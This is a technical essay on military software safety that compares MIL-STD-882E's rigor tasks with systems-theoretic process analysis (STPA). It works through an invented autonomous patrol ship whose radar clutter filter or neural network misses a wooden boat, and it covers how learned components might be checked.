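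4. Software that does what its specification requires is safe.

If all four hold, software that has received the required rigor is safe enough to use, though the standard does not quite claim this. It says the rigor tasks increase confidence that software will "perform as specified" and remove some contributors to hazards, and it treats a separate hazard analysis as equally essential. In practice, program staff can overlook this distinction. The official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated a catastrophic loss of flight displays as improbable, and the only mitigations it considered were redundant hardware and rigorous software development.

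That example comes from Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. She argues that software can meet its specification and still be unsafe, because almost all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, often omissions. Rigor in development has no effect on whether the requirements are complete or accurate. Systems engineers are responsible for getting them right before the programmers start.

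The clutter filter shows how this can happen even at the highest level of rigor. Its rule is to discard any echo that is both weak and intermittent. Three tests are enough for full MC/DC: a weak, intermittent echo, which the filter should discard, and a strong, intermittent echo and a weak, persistent one, which it should keep. The filter passes all three. A code walkthrough would find no errors either, because the code matches the rule. At sea, the filter would discard the boat's weak, intermittent echo, and the ship would run the boat down.

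Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that the work required at indices 1 to 3 includes requirements analysis. The joint guide tells developers to derive safety requirements from the hazard analyses and to test how the software responds to abnormal inputs. If a reviewer asked what else could produce a weak, intermittent echo, the filter would be rejected. Leveson's claim that rigor has *no* effect on requirements is therefore too strong if "rigor" means everything the standard demands.

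That reply has limits, because reviewers only compare the requirements with the hazards on the list. If nobody has listed boats that look like waves, every requirement can trace to a hazard without any of them covering those boats. The guide also lets buyers and developers tailor the tasks. Its example of acceptable tailoring is to drop the correctness and completeness review for less severe requirements when a rapid program is short of time and money. Requirements tied to a fatal hazard would still be reviewed, but the example suggests that this review is considered one of the easier tasks to cut.

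As software becomes more dangerous, the scheme also puts most of the additional work into finding coding errors, which, on Leveson's account, cause the fewest accidents. Moving from index 3 to index 2 adds analysis of the design, and moving from 2 to 1 adds analysis of the code. The requirements, design, coding and testing tasks that the joint guide reserves for index 1 all deal with the code. Coding errors can kill people, and index 1 software should get this scrutiny. But a program with a fixed budget would do better to spend more on finding hazards before it pays for the last few percent of structural coverage.

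### Rigor tasks for a neural network

Suppose the program replaces the clutter filter with a neural network, which is software whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts using examples. The network learns to tell boats from waves using thousands of labelled radar pictures, so nobody writes a rule about weak echoes.

The first steps of the standard still work for machine-learned functions, but problems begin with the tasks that follow. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) examines a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages, and it finds no gap in the usual method for identifying safety-significant functions. A function gets the same severity, control category and index whether a programmer wrote it or a machine learned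 it.

| Task | What it can still show for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Tracing requirements | Engineers can link "detect a five-metre wooden boat at 600 metres" to training data and tests, but not to the part of the network that carries it out |
| Code review | Reviewers can check the code that trains and runs the network, but that code looks the same whether the network has learned to see boats or not |
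| Structural coverage | Very little, because a typical network performs nearly all its calculations on every picture, so a single test can run almost every statement |
| Testing abnormal inputs | Still useful, and more important than before, although testers can only sample the possibilities |
| Regression testing | Still useful, but retraining can change behaviour anywhere, so testers have to repeat everything |

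Exhaustive testing is not possible for a learned function that takes images as input, because even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10 to the power of 24,082 possible versions. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the index 1 tasks would probably be impossible for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic mishap. Under the standard's rule for incomplete work, the program would then have to record a High risk, however well the network performed in trials.

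Their main remedy is to give the network less control. A program should first explain why ordinary code would not do, and then why the function has to be autonomous. If a person or conventional software can check the network's output, the function may move to category 3, which changes the index for a fatal hazard from 1 to the less demanding 2. Index 2 still requires analysis of the design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what that means for a network that even its developer only partly understands. The joint guide also requires condition/decision coverage at index 2, which is hardly more informative for a network than MC/DC.

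### What US guidance puts in their place

The 2021 guide for unmanned systems recommends limits on the unpredictable component. Its 36 short precepts cover managing, operating and designing these systems. The precepts are recommendations, but a program that departs from one should document its reasons, and the risk acceptance authority should review any risk this adds.

The guide's main safeguard is the "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which a person or conventional software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can intervene. On the patrol ship, the network would propose a course, and a small monitoring program would check whether that course passed too close to anything the infrared camera had detected. If it did, a simple recovery routine would slow the ship or turn it away. Engineers could trace, review and test the monitor and the recovery routine by ordinary methods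 because both are conventional code.

This is the most convincing of the available answers because it applies rigorous methods to the part of the system where they work. Its weakness is that the monitor needs its own way of detecting boats. If it relied on the network's list, it would approve a collision course with any boat the network had missed. Leveson's objection also applies to the monitor, because its requirements can be wrong.

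If a system keeps learning in service, each change to its decision logic invalidates the earlier validation. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that newly learned behaviour not affect safety functions until someone has validated it, and that operators be able to switch learning off. A ship could still record data on patrol so that engineers can retrain and retest the network ashore.

Navy researchers have tried to write new rigor tasks for the learned component itself. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) presents fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. How many of them apply depends on how much confidence a program needs. Nagy's earlier paper with Sivapragasam gives examples of the questions involved, such as whether the training data match the conditions the system will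 meet and whether corrupted inputs call for additional training examples. For the patrol ship, these questions could reveal that the training set contains no wooden boats. They suit a network better than a coverage target does, but nobody has shown how many satisfactory answers would justify the same confidence as a complete set of index 1 tasks.

The standard does not yet include any of this. The Air Force drafted revision F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft included an unfinished criticality index for AI.

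Individual services have begun to address the gap themselves. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reported that the Army's aviation and missile safety office was rewriting its software safety regulation to cover AI, including its criteria for software control and level of rigor. The office expected to receive systems whose decisions a person could override, but did not yet expect systems without that option. It had also adopted STPA as a supplement, although Mutuel calls such methods a possible approach but "not a complete solution".

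Jin (2025) proposes a department-wide framework based on claims about an AI system, similar to the British safety case. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) draws on the car industry's standard because the military one gives little detail on which mitigations suit each level of risk. ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctions, so it could help with faulty electronics but would help less with a neural network that runs without malfunctioning and still fails to detect a boat.

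For now, a program with a learned steering function has to write its own list of tasks and get its military department to approve any change to the standard's tables. Under the standard's guidance, a tailored table should meet or exceed the rigor of the original. A program that wants to replace code analysis with checks on training data would therefore have to argue that the two are equivalent, although there is no agreed way to compare them.

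## How systems-theoretic process analysis works

The software tasks in MIL-STD-882E mostly check code against its requirements, so a program also needs a way to find missing requirements. STPA provides one. Analysts look for what could cause a dangerous command, and each cause they find leads to a new requirement.

### Accidents as a control problem

STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, attributes accidents to inadequate control, meaning that nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. Each limit is a safety constraint, such as "the ship must always have room to stop or turn away from other vessels". A broken part can violate a constraint, and so can working parts that interact unsafely.

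*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. When liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief valves had worked as designed. The operators had added heat because the reactor seemed slow to start, and everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

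STAMP describes people, software and organizations in the same terms. A controller gives commands to a controlled process and uses feedback from it to update its process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. In software, the process model is a set of stored values, and in a person it is usually called a mental model. An algorithm, or a person's training and judgement, then determines the next command from the process model. The Moerdijk operators' process model was wrong, and their feedback could not correct it because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots.

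A control structure is a diagram of these relationships, with commands going down and feedback coming up. It shows who has authority over what, but not how the parts are physically connected. An arrow from a supervisor to a ship means that the supervisor can send an order, though the ship may still fail to receive it or carry it out.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The patrol ship that ran down a fishing boat illustrates all four steps. The ship and all the figures in its analysis are invented. Navigation software steers the ship, while a supervisor ashore watches a display over a satellite link and can order the ship to stop.

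The method's handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), starts with losses, which are whatever the people with a stake in the system are unwilling to lose. The term covers more than "mishap" does in MIL-STD-882E. For military systems, Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, lists a failed mission and leaked information alongside deaths and damage. The patrol ship's analysts might choose three losses:

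- **L-1:** Death or injury of people on other vessels
- **L-2:** Damage to the ship or to another vessel
- **L-3:** Failure of the patrol mission

They then list the hazards, with the losses that each could cause in brackets:

- **H-1:** The ship is too close to another vessel to stop or turn away in time [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- **H-2:** The ship is in water too shallow for its hull [L-2, L-3]

A hazard must be a state of the whole system that the designers never want. "Ship under way at night" does not qualify because the ship has to sail at night. "Radar failure" does not qualify either because it is only one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from it may never consider how H-1 could occur while the radar is working. Leveson and Thomas also exclude the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions because it does not specify the danger. They suggest a limit of about seven to ten hazards,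 which analysts can split into more detailed ones later.

Analysts derive a safety constraint from each hazard by stating what must be true to prevent it. For H-1, the ship must always have room to stop or turn away. A further constraint requires that, if the ship does get too close, something must detect this and reduce the harm.

### Step 2: the control structure

The analysts now draw the control structure. For the patrol ship, it has three controllers, one above the other.

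| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What the process model must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations commander | Patrol area, speed limit, permission to sail | Supervisor's reports | Traffic in the area, limits of the ship's sensors |
| Supervisor ashore | Stop order | Ship's position and course, list of detected vessels | Positions of nearby vessels, the software's next move, state of the link |
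| Navigation software | Rudder and engine orders, including an avoiding turn | Radar echoes, position, speed | Positions and movements of nearby vessels, depth of water |

The handbook derives feedback from responsibilities. The supervisor is responsible for stopping the ship if the software overlooks a vessel. To do that, the supervisor needs information about vessels that does not come from the software's own list, and the table contains no such feedback.

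This is a serious flaw, and an alert analyst could find it halfway through the method. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram sometimes makes flaws obvious. The remaining steps are for finding the flaws that people overlook.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways in which this can happen:

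1. The controller does not give a command that is needed.
2. The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
3. The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops a continuing command too soon or holds it for too long.

Analysts write each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. Slashes separate the parts in this example: "Navigation software / does not provide / the avoiding turn / when a vessel is within 600 metres on the ship's course / [H-1]". The table applies the same form to two commands.

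| Type | Navigation software: avoiding turn | Supervisor: stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | **UCA-1:** Navigation software does not provide the avoiding turn when a vessel is within 600 metres on the ship's course [H-1] | **UCA-5:** Supervisor does not provide the stop order when the ship is holding course towards a vessel [H-1] |
| Provided | **UCA-2:** Navigation software provides the avoiding turn when another vessel is close on the side the ship turns towards [H-1] | **UCA-6:** Supervisor provides the stop order when a vessel behind is too close to avoid the ship [H-1] |
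| Wrong time or order | **UCA-3:** Navigation software provides the avoiding turn too late, when a vessel ahead is less than 250 metres away [H-1] | **UCA-7:** Supervisor provides the stop order too late, when a vessel ahead is less than 250 metres away [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | **UCA-4:** Navigation software stops providing the avoiding turn too soon, before the ship is clear of the vessel [H-1] | Does not apply, because the stop order is a single signal |

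The context has to describe the actual conditions at sea, not the controller's beliefs about them. Writing "when the software has classed a boat as clutter" in UCA-1 would be a mistake because it names one cause and so hides the others. Analysts also record an unsafe control action even when a safeguard already exists. They include UCA-1 even though the supervisor can order a stop, because in the worst case the supervisor does not give that order.

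In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) expressed this step mathematically by representing an unsafe control action as four items (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is "provided" or "not provided", CA is the command and C is the context. The analyst derives several variables from the hazards, and a combination of their values makes up the context. Extra table columns cover timing.

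Three variables might matter for the avoiding turn: whether there is no vessel ahead, one far enough away to avoid, or one too close to avoid; whether there is a vessel on the side the ship would turn towards; and whether the water on that side is deep or shallow. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. The analyst considers both giving and withholding the command in each context, which makes 24 cases.

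Going through every case can expose problems that nobody would think to look for. If one vessel is ahead and another is on the side of the turn, both turning and not turning lead to H-1. No rule about when to turn can solve this, so the software needs another command, such as one to slow down.

### Step 4: a loss scenario in which everything works

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong:

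1. The controller receives correct information but still gives an unsafe command.
2. The information does not show the true state of the process.
3. The controller gives a safe command, which does not reach the process properly.
4. The command arrives, but the process does not respond as it should.

In each class, the analyst has to look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not.

UCA-1 and UCA-5 can happen together if the software's clutter rule deletes the wooden boat's weak, intermittent echo. The boat is 600 metres ahead of the ship, but the software's list shows no vessel there, so the ship holds course at 10 metres a second. To save satellite capacity, the ship sends only this list ashore, not the radar picture. The supervisor's display matches the list and shows open water. The supervisor's instructions are to stop the ship if it heads for a vessel on the display, and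 since none appears, the supervisor does nothing. After 35 seconds the boat is 250 metres away and the ship can no longer avoid it.

As in the original accident, no part has failed. The link delivered the list, and the supervisor followed the procedure.

This is a class 1 scenario for the navigation software, because the echo reached the software and the clutter rule discarded it. It is a class 2 scenario for the supervisor, because the display did not show the boat. The class depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundaries between components. If the clutter rule were inside the radar set, the software's scenario would also be class 2. This would not matter much, because the classes guide the search, and either one would lead the analyst to the rule.

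Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing a scenario to a list of factors. "Weak echo" and "limited satellite capacity" look harmless in a list, and an analyst sees the danger only by tracing how both affect the display.

STPA also covers failures. In one class 4 scenario, the software orders the avoiding turn but the rudder jams. A class 3 scenario can occur without a failure, such as when the supervisor's stop order arrives 40 seconds late because a large file is ahead of it on the satellite link.

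### From the scenario to requirements

The analysts can turn each unsafe control action around, as they did with the hazards. UCA-1 becomes "Navigation software must provide the avoiding turn when a vessel is within 600 metres on the ship's course". That is correct but would not have saved the boat, because the software had no vessel on its list. The scenario leads to more useful requirements:

- **R-1:** The software must treat a weak, intermittent echo as a possible vessel until a sensor other than the radar has found nothing there [UCA-1].
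- **R-2:** The software must slow the ship while a possible vessel is ahead [UCA-1, UCA-3].
- **R-3:** The supervisor's display must show possible vessels, along with an infrared picture that does not pass through the clutter rule [UCA-5].
- **R-4:** The ship must stay below a speed that leaves the supervisor time to act [UCA-7].

R-4 needs a numerical speed limit. Suppose the ship needs up to 250 metres to stop, and it takes 35 seconds for the picture to reach the shore, the supervisor to recognise a boat and decide, and the order to travel back. If the sensors detect a boat at D metres, the highest acceptable speed in metres per second is (D − 250) ÷ 35. At 600 metres this gives 10 metres a second, or just under 20 knots. If the swell hides boats until they are 400 metres away, it gives 4.3 metres a second, or about 8 knots. The ship would therefore have to slow down in rough water even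 when its display shows no boats.

These requirements have drawbacks. R-2 slows the ship whenever a wave looks like a boat, which could ruin the patrol and cause L-3. STPA reveals this conflict, but someone still has to resolve it. An engineer who wants to drop R-2 two years later can use the references in brackets to trace it through UCA-1 and H-1 to the people in the boat it is meant to protect.

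A buyer can now ask for STPA by citing SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The standard defines the method's terms and steps and the documents that an analysis must produce, and its scope includes defence contracts that mandate STPA. Vernacchia, who chaired the task force, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on the standard over five years, and that it sets out what an analysis requires while a companion document covers how to do it.

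### Human controllers

The analyst applies the same four steps to a person as to a computer, as with the supervisor in the table of unsafe control actions. When searching for causes, though, the analyst has to explain why the person's action seemed sensible at the time, so a scenario that gives only "supervisor error" as the cause is unfinished.

Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. The pilots needed to know that the reversers had not deployed, so more training in braking would not have helped much.

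Thomas's 2025 procedure has prompts for finding such causes, including ways a process model might go wrong. The model may never receive an update, receive one too late, or start from a default that nobody has checked. On the patrol ship, the supervisor's display might be blank for some seconds after the satellite link reconnects, and a blank display looks the same as one showing an empty sea. This suggests another requirement, that the display must distinguish "no vessels" from "no data".

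Researchers have also written extensions for human and organizational factors, and SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) has a separate appendix on human-machine interaction. The basic method already treats an operator's mistake as something to explain, which is a large improvement on only assigning it a probability. But analysts who have never watched a supervisor at work will probably invent explanations that are too simple.

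### Several controllers of one process

Two controllers can cause an accident even when each would be safe alone. Leveson and Thomas compare controllers that act side by side with controllers in a chain of command. Side-by-side controllers can react quickly because any of them can stop the process, but each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. A chain of command makes responsibility clearer but slows the response.

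Suppose the patrol ship's designers add a manual mode, in which the supervisor steers directly. The supervisor switches to it to pass a buoy, and then the link drops. The software's process model still shows the supervisor as steering, so the software gives no avoiding turns. The supervisor assumes that the software has taken over again. Neither controller steers the ship for the next few minutes, although both are behaving as their designers intended.

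An analyst who examined each controller separately could miss this. By examining both process models together, the analyst can derive requirements for the handover: only one controller may steer at a time, both must have the same record of which one is steering, and control must return to the software within a set number of seconds after the link drops.

One controller can also change another while the system is running. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to software that adjusts its own behaviour. They place the part that makes the adjustments in the control structure as a controller with unsafe control actions of its own. They also sort adjustments by the assurance each needs:

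| Kind of adjustment | Assurance needed | Patrol ship example |
|---|---|---|
| Does not affect a safety function | None beyond confirming this | Changing how often the ship sends engine data |
| Chosen from options that are safe in all conditions | Proof for each option before use | Choosing between two tested turning rates |
| Chosen from options that are safe only in some conditions | A check, while running, that those conditions hold | Choosing a stronger clutter filter in rough seas |
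| Not defined or not shown to be safe in advance | A full safety assessment while running | Creating a new filter at sea |

For the stronger filter, an analyst would write "Filter manager provides the strong setting when small boats are nearby [H-1]". The check would then need a way to detect small boats without the filter. Diemert and Weber tried the extension on three systems from the literature. Their results show that analysts can apply it, but not how many dangerous adjustments it would miss.

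### Learned components

If a neural network replaces the clutter rule, the first three steps stay the same. Step 4 becomes harder because there is no rule to read. The cause may be the choice of training pictures, made months before the ship sailed.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, five of them on autonomous ships. Only two of the 31 included the system's development as well as its operation. The paper proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data, training the network, evaluating it and deploying it.

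On the patrol ship, the team that assembles the training data would become a controller. Its command is to approve a set of radar pictures, and its feedback is the network's score on a test. The unsafe control action would be "Data team approves the training set when it contains no wooden boats in a swell [H-1]". In one loss scenario, the test pictures come from the same calm-water trials as the training pictures, the network scores 99%, and the team has no reason to look further. The requirement is to test the network on pictures from the seas where the ship will patrol.

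DeepSTPA also extends the diagram into the network, giving each layer its own box. This part is less convincing, because Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and a layer only multiplies numbers. The boxes also don't show what each layer has learned. Qi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier STPA of an automatic braking system, mainly by looking at how much more their control structure contained. A larger diagram gives analysts more to examine, but it may not help them find more of the dangerous flaws.

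*Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, 2025) takes a simpler approach that draws on the car industry's work on sensor limits. It separates a weakness in perception from the condition that triggers it. In one example, a car is poor at perceiving lanes, snow covers a kerb, and the car drives over the kerb near people at a bus stop. For the patrol ship, the weakness is poor detection of small wooden boats and the trigger is a swell. Testers can then vary the trigger and measure how quickly detection gets worse, even if nobody can explain how the network works.

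### What STPA does not provide

STPA does not produce probabilities, such as how often the ship will meet a wooden boat in a swell or how often the clutter rule will delete the echo. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not on the likelihood of failures. Thomas defended this in the 2012 report by arguing that a known flaw in a requirement needs fixing, while a probability for an unknown flaw only expresses ignorance. This argument is persuasive for the clutter rule but less so for the number of boats in the patrol area, which someone could count and an official would want to know before paying for an infrared camera.

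The method does not prove that an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that claim covers only the list of types. Analysts can still omit a hazard, a controller or a context. If the control structure leaves out the engineers who update the clutter rule ashore, no later step will lead analysts to consider what happens when those engineers send a bad update.

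The search for scenarios depends most on the people doing it. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) quotes Leveson's description of this step as "the usual 'magic' one". Thomas developed the four classes partly in response to practitioners who found the step too ad hoc. The classes make gaps easier to spot, and Thomas reports that they often reveal previously unknown flaws, though they also add rules to teach. But on one real project, the causes within a class came from asking subject experts, which took less than 15 minutes. If none of the experts on the patrol ship had ever seen a wooden boat on radar in a swell, they might answer the question "why would the software hold course?" with a list of faults and not mention clutter.

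Finally, ranking STPA's results does not help much with budgeting. Stakeholders can rank the losses, and each result can take the rank of the losses it leads to. However, all seven unsafe control actions in the patrol ship example lead to H-1, which can kill people, so they all rank first. A manager who can afford only one of the four requirements this year needs another basis for choosing.

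## Fitting the two methods together

MIL-STD-882E provides risk levels, a permanent record of hazards, and an official who must sign for the remaining risk, all of which STPA lacks. The standard also leaves the choice of analysis technique open, so a program can run STPA within its process. However, the two methods fit together less closely than STPA's supporters suggest.

Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* simply lists STPA as compliant with the standard. Abrecht (2016) makes the detailed argument in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson. The thesis used STPA to find problems that earlier analyses of a Navy supply vessel had missed. Abrecht argues that STPA can meet all eight elements "directly or indirectly" and that it suits Task 205, the system hazard analysis, better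 than any other technique.

### The eight elements

| Element | Abrecht's argument | What the program still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Document the approach | STPA examines the management structure and how safety decisions pass through it | Write the plan, set up the hazard tracking system, and define how officials accept risk |
| 2. Identify hazards | STPA covers hardware, software, people, use and environment | Search mishap and health records, and look for hazards such as toxic materials |
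| 3. Assess risk | Users choose the losses, which brings in the intended use and environment | Assign a severity category and a probability level |
| 4. Identify mitigations | STPA produces requirements of every kind in the order of precedence | Estimate how far each measure would reduce the risk |
| 5. Reduce risk | Outside the formal method, but the results help designers | Choose measures, pay for them and build them |
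| 6. Verify the reduction | Outside the formal method, but the results help document the reduction | Test or inspect each measure |
| 7. Accept risk | Outside the formal method | Obtain the official's signature |
| 8. Manage risk in service | Outside the formal method, but analysts can repeat STPA at any time | Watch for changes and keep the record up to date |

STPA does most of the work of element 2 and produces the list of measures for element 4. It only supports the other six.

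Even for element 2, Abrecht's quotation of the standard omits the instruction to use mishap data, occupational health data and lessons from similar systems. STPA does not prompt analysts to look at these. If mechanics clean the patrol ship's engine with a toxic solvent, an analyst using STPA could describe the hazard as an unsafe command by the yard manager, but a health specialist with a list of the ship's materials would find it sooner.

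The argument is weakest for element 3. Abrecht says that STPA meets the element's "intent" but deliberately assigns no probabilities. Severity is easy to derive, because a loss that includes death is Catastrophic, but the standard requires the rating to include probability as well.

Abrecht is right to put the last four elements outside the method. In particular, no analysis could deliver acceptance. An official can use STPA to learn how the ship might kill somebody, but must still judge whether the patrol is worth that risk.

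### Task 205

Abrecht has a better case here. Task 205 requires the contractor to consider timing errors, design errors, degraded performance, functional failures and inadvertent functioning. It also treats a person as a component that receives inputs and initiates outputs, which is close to STPA's idea of a controller. Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis, is even closer to STPA. It requires design criteria for software commands that are inadvertent, missing, untimely or of the wrong magnitude, which closely resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

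But Abrecht goes too far in calling STPA the only technique that can address everything in Task 205. The task covers common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts. A control structure shows who commands what and leaves out the physical connections. If the patrol ship's radar and infrared camera draw power from the same cable, a fault tree or a wiring review is more likely to expose the problem. The task also requires the contractor to determine whether the system meets its specified requirements, which takes design reviews and test results. STPA can be the main technique for the task if other methods cover these gaps.

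### Hazards, scenarios and the missing probability

Because the two methods define "hazard" differently, a team that combines them carelessly will record different kinds of things as hazards. In an example from the car industry, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, analysed a fully automated car at the manufacturer Continental and listed 176 hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest a limit of about ten for a whole system. One of the 176 was that the vehicle "receives wrong environmental model data", which in STPA is a possible cause of a hazard.

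The solution is to decide in advance where each STPA result goes. The loss goes in the record's mishap field, the STPA hazard in its hazard field, and the loss scenario in its causal factor field. Hazards found outside STPA, such as a fuel hose above a hot exhaust, have their own records. Two kinds of STPA result do not belong in the hazard record. A scenario that leads only to mission failure has no severity category, so it should go to the engineers who manage performance requirements. Leveson also counts intentional losses, such as sabotage. These fall outside the standard's definition of a mishap and should go to the security staff.

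The number of scenarios causes a different problem. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found 129 unsafe scenarios for 27 unsafe control actions, or nearly five each. At that rate, the patrol ship's seven unsafe control actions would produce about 33 scenarios, all leading to the same collision. Giving each scenario its own line in the log could hide the total risk. Suppose that 20 separate scenarios each have a 1 in 2 million chance per year of killing someone. Each line is Improbable, so its risk is Medium and the program manager can accept it. Together they have a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is Remote, so the total risk is Serious and a more senior official must decide whether to accept it.

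If a hazard and all its scenarios share one line, an engineer might fix one scenario and close the record. A program should keep a parent record for each hazard and a child record for each scenario, with its own measures, tests and status. An official accepts the risk of the hazard as a whole, and the parent record stays open until every scenario either has a verified fix or is included in that accepted risk.

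STPA does not supply a probability, but the standard requires a probability level when an official accepts the risk, unless the program's military department has approved an alternative. The probability entry can therefore stay open during the analysis but not when the ship sails. Until then, the record should state why nobody has estimated the probability and what evidence could settle it. The program should also treat the risk as High if a death is possible, which extends the standard's rule for incomplete analysis of the most critical software. Which alternatives deserve approval is a separate dispute.

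### A combined procedure

1. The buyer names Task 205 in the contract and specifies the technique. The task has a place for this. If the buyer leaves it empty, the contractor needs the program manager's approval of a technique before starting. A suitable clause would be: "The contractor shall perform Task 205 using STPA as defined in SAE International's STPA standard, and shall enter every loss scenario in the hazard tracking system." The buyer should also name Task 106 for detailed hazard records, Tasks 303 and 401 for testing, and Task 304 for later changes. If the radar is a commercial product, the contract should secure access to its processing rules, or the analysts may never see the clutter filter.

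2. The contractor identifies losses and hazards and draws a first control structure before settling on a design. The standard's guidance does not apply Task 205 to the earliest program phase, so this work fits better under Task 203, which derives design requirements from hazards.

3. Analysts rate severity as soon as they have the hazards, and give each software function a control category. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues use a similar order for cars. They take the hazards from STPA, rate them by the car standard's own method, and then return to STPA for the unsafe control actions. An early rating shows which parts of the control structure deserve the most time.

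4. Analysts find the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Reliability engineers study the hardware failures that appear in them, such as a jammed rudder, and check for shared cables and power supplies.

5. Safety staff enter the results as parent and child records.

6. Engineers sort the possible measures by the standard's order of precedence and select some of them. Analysts then repeat the affected parts of STPA, because a new measure can create a new scenario.

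7. Testers check each selected measure against the scenario that led to it.

8. The appropriate official decides whether to accept the remaining risk, first for the sea trials and again before the ship enters service. The official should see the open scenarios as well as the risk code.

9. After the ship enters service, the program office monitors the assumptions behind the analysis. The patrol ship could log every weak echo that the camera later identifies as a boat. If these become more common, the ship may have moved into busier waters than its designers expected. Task 304 applies the same safety process to proposed changes, deficiency reports and mishaps.

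The log in the last step would also provide some of the evidence for the open probability entry, since it records how often the ship meets boats of the kind the old filter rejected.

### A hazard record for the clutter scenario

The record below uses the main fields of Task 106, with extra rows for the unsafe control actions and the software rating. It covers the patrol ship as first designed, and all the details are invented.

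| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: The ship is too close to another vessel to stop or turn away in time |
| Mishap | The ship runs down a small boat and kills people aboard |
| System and subsystems | Patrol ship: navigation software, radar, supervisor's display |
| Applicability | Navigation software release 1.0 |
| System mode | Under way with the software steering, with or without the satellite link |
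| Causal factor | The clutter rule deletes the weak, intermittent echo of a wooden boat in a swell. The ship sends only the software's list ashore, so the supervisor sees open water. No part fails. |
| Unsafe control actions | UCA-1 (no avoiding turn) and UCA-5 (no stop order) |
| Effects | The ship holds its course towards the boat |
| Severity | Catastrophic (1) |
| Software control category | 1, because no independent safeguard can stop the ship |
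| Software criticality index | 1 |
| Initial risk code | 1, probability open: nobody knows how often the ship will meet such boats or how often the rule will delete them |
| Target risk code | 1, probability open |
| Event risk code | For the sea trials: to be set from the trial plan |
| Requirements references | R-1 to R-4 |
| Status | Open |
| Responsible person | Lead navigation engineer |
| Risk acceptance | Component acquisition executive while the probability is open, with the user representative's formal agreement; not yet signed |
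| Log | Record opened after the first STPA; R-1 revised after a second analysis |

The engineers then record the possible measures, including the one they rejected.

| Order of precedence | Measure | Decision | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate by design | Remove the clutter rule | Rejected, because the ship would swerve to avoid waves | None needed |
| 2. Alter the design | Treat a weak echo as a possible vessel (R-1), slow down while one is ahead (R-2), and limit speed to suit the detection range (R-4) | Selected | Replay recorded radar data, then run at an unoccupied wooden boat |
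| 3. Add an engineered device | Fit an infrared camera with its own computer that can stop the engines | Selected | Hide the boat from the navigation software and see whether the camera stops the ship |
| 4. Provide a warning | Show possible vessels and the infrared picture ashore (R-3), with an alarm | Selected | Time supervisors who do not know when a boat will appear |
| 5. Use procedures and training | Keep the ship out of fishing grounds in a heavy swell | Selected until the other measures pass their tests | Compare patrol orders with the ship's track |

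STPA produces requirements in no particular order, so it is useful to sort them. A better display ashore might be the cheapest of the four to implement, but it ranks fourth because it works only if the supervisor notices the boat in time.

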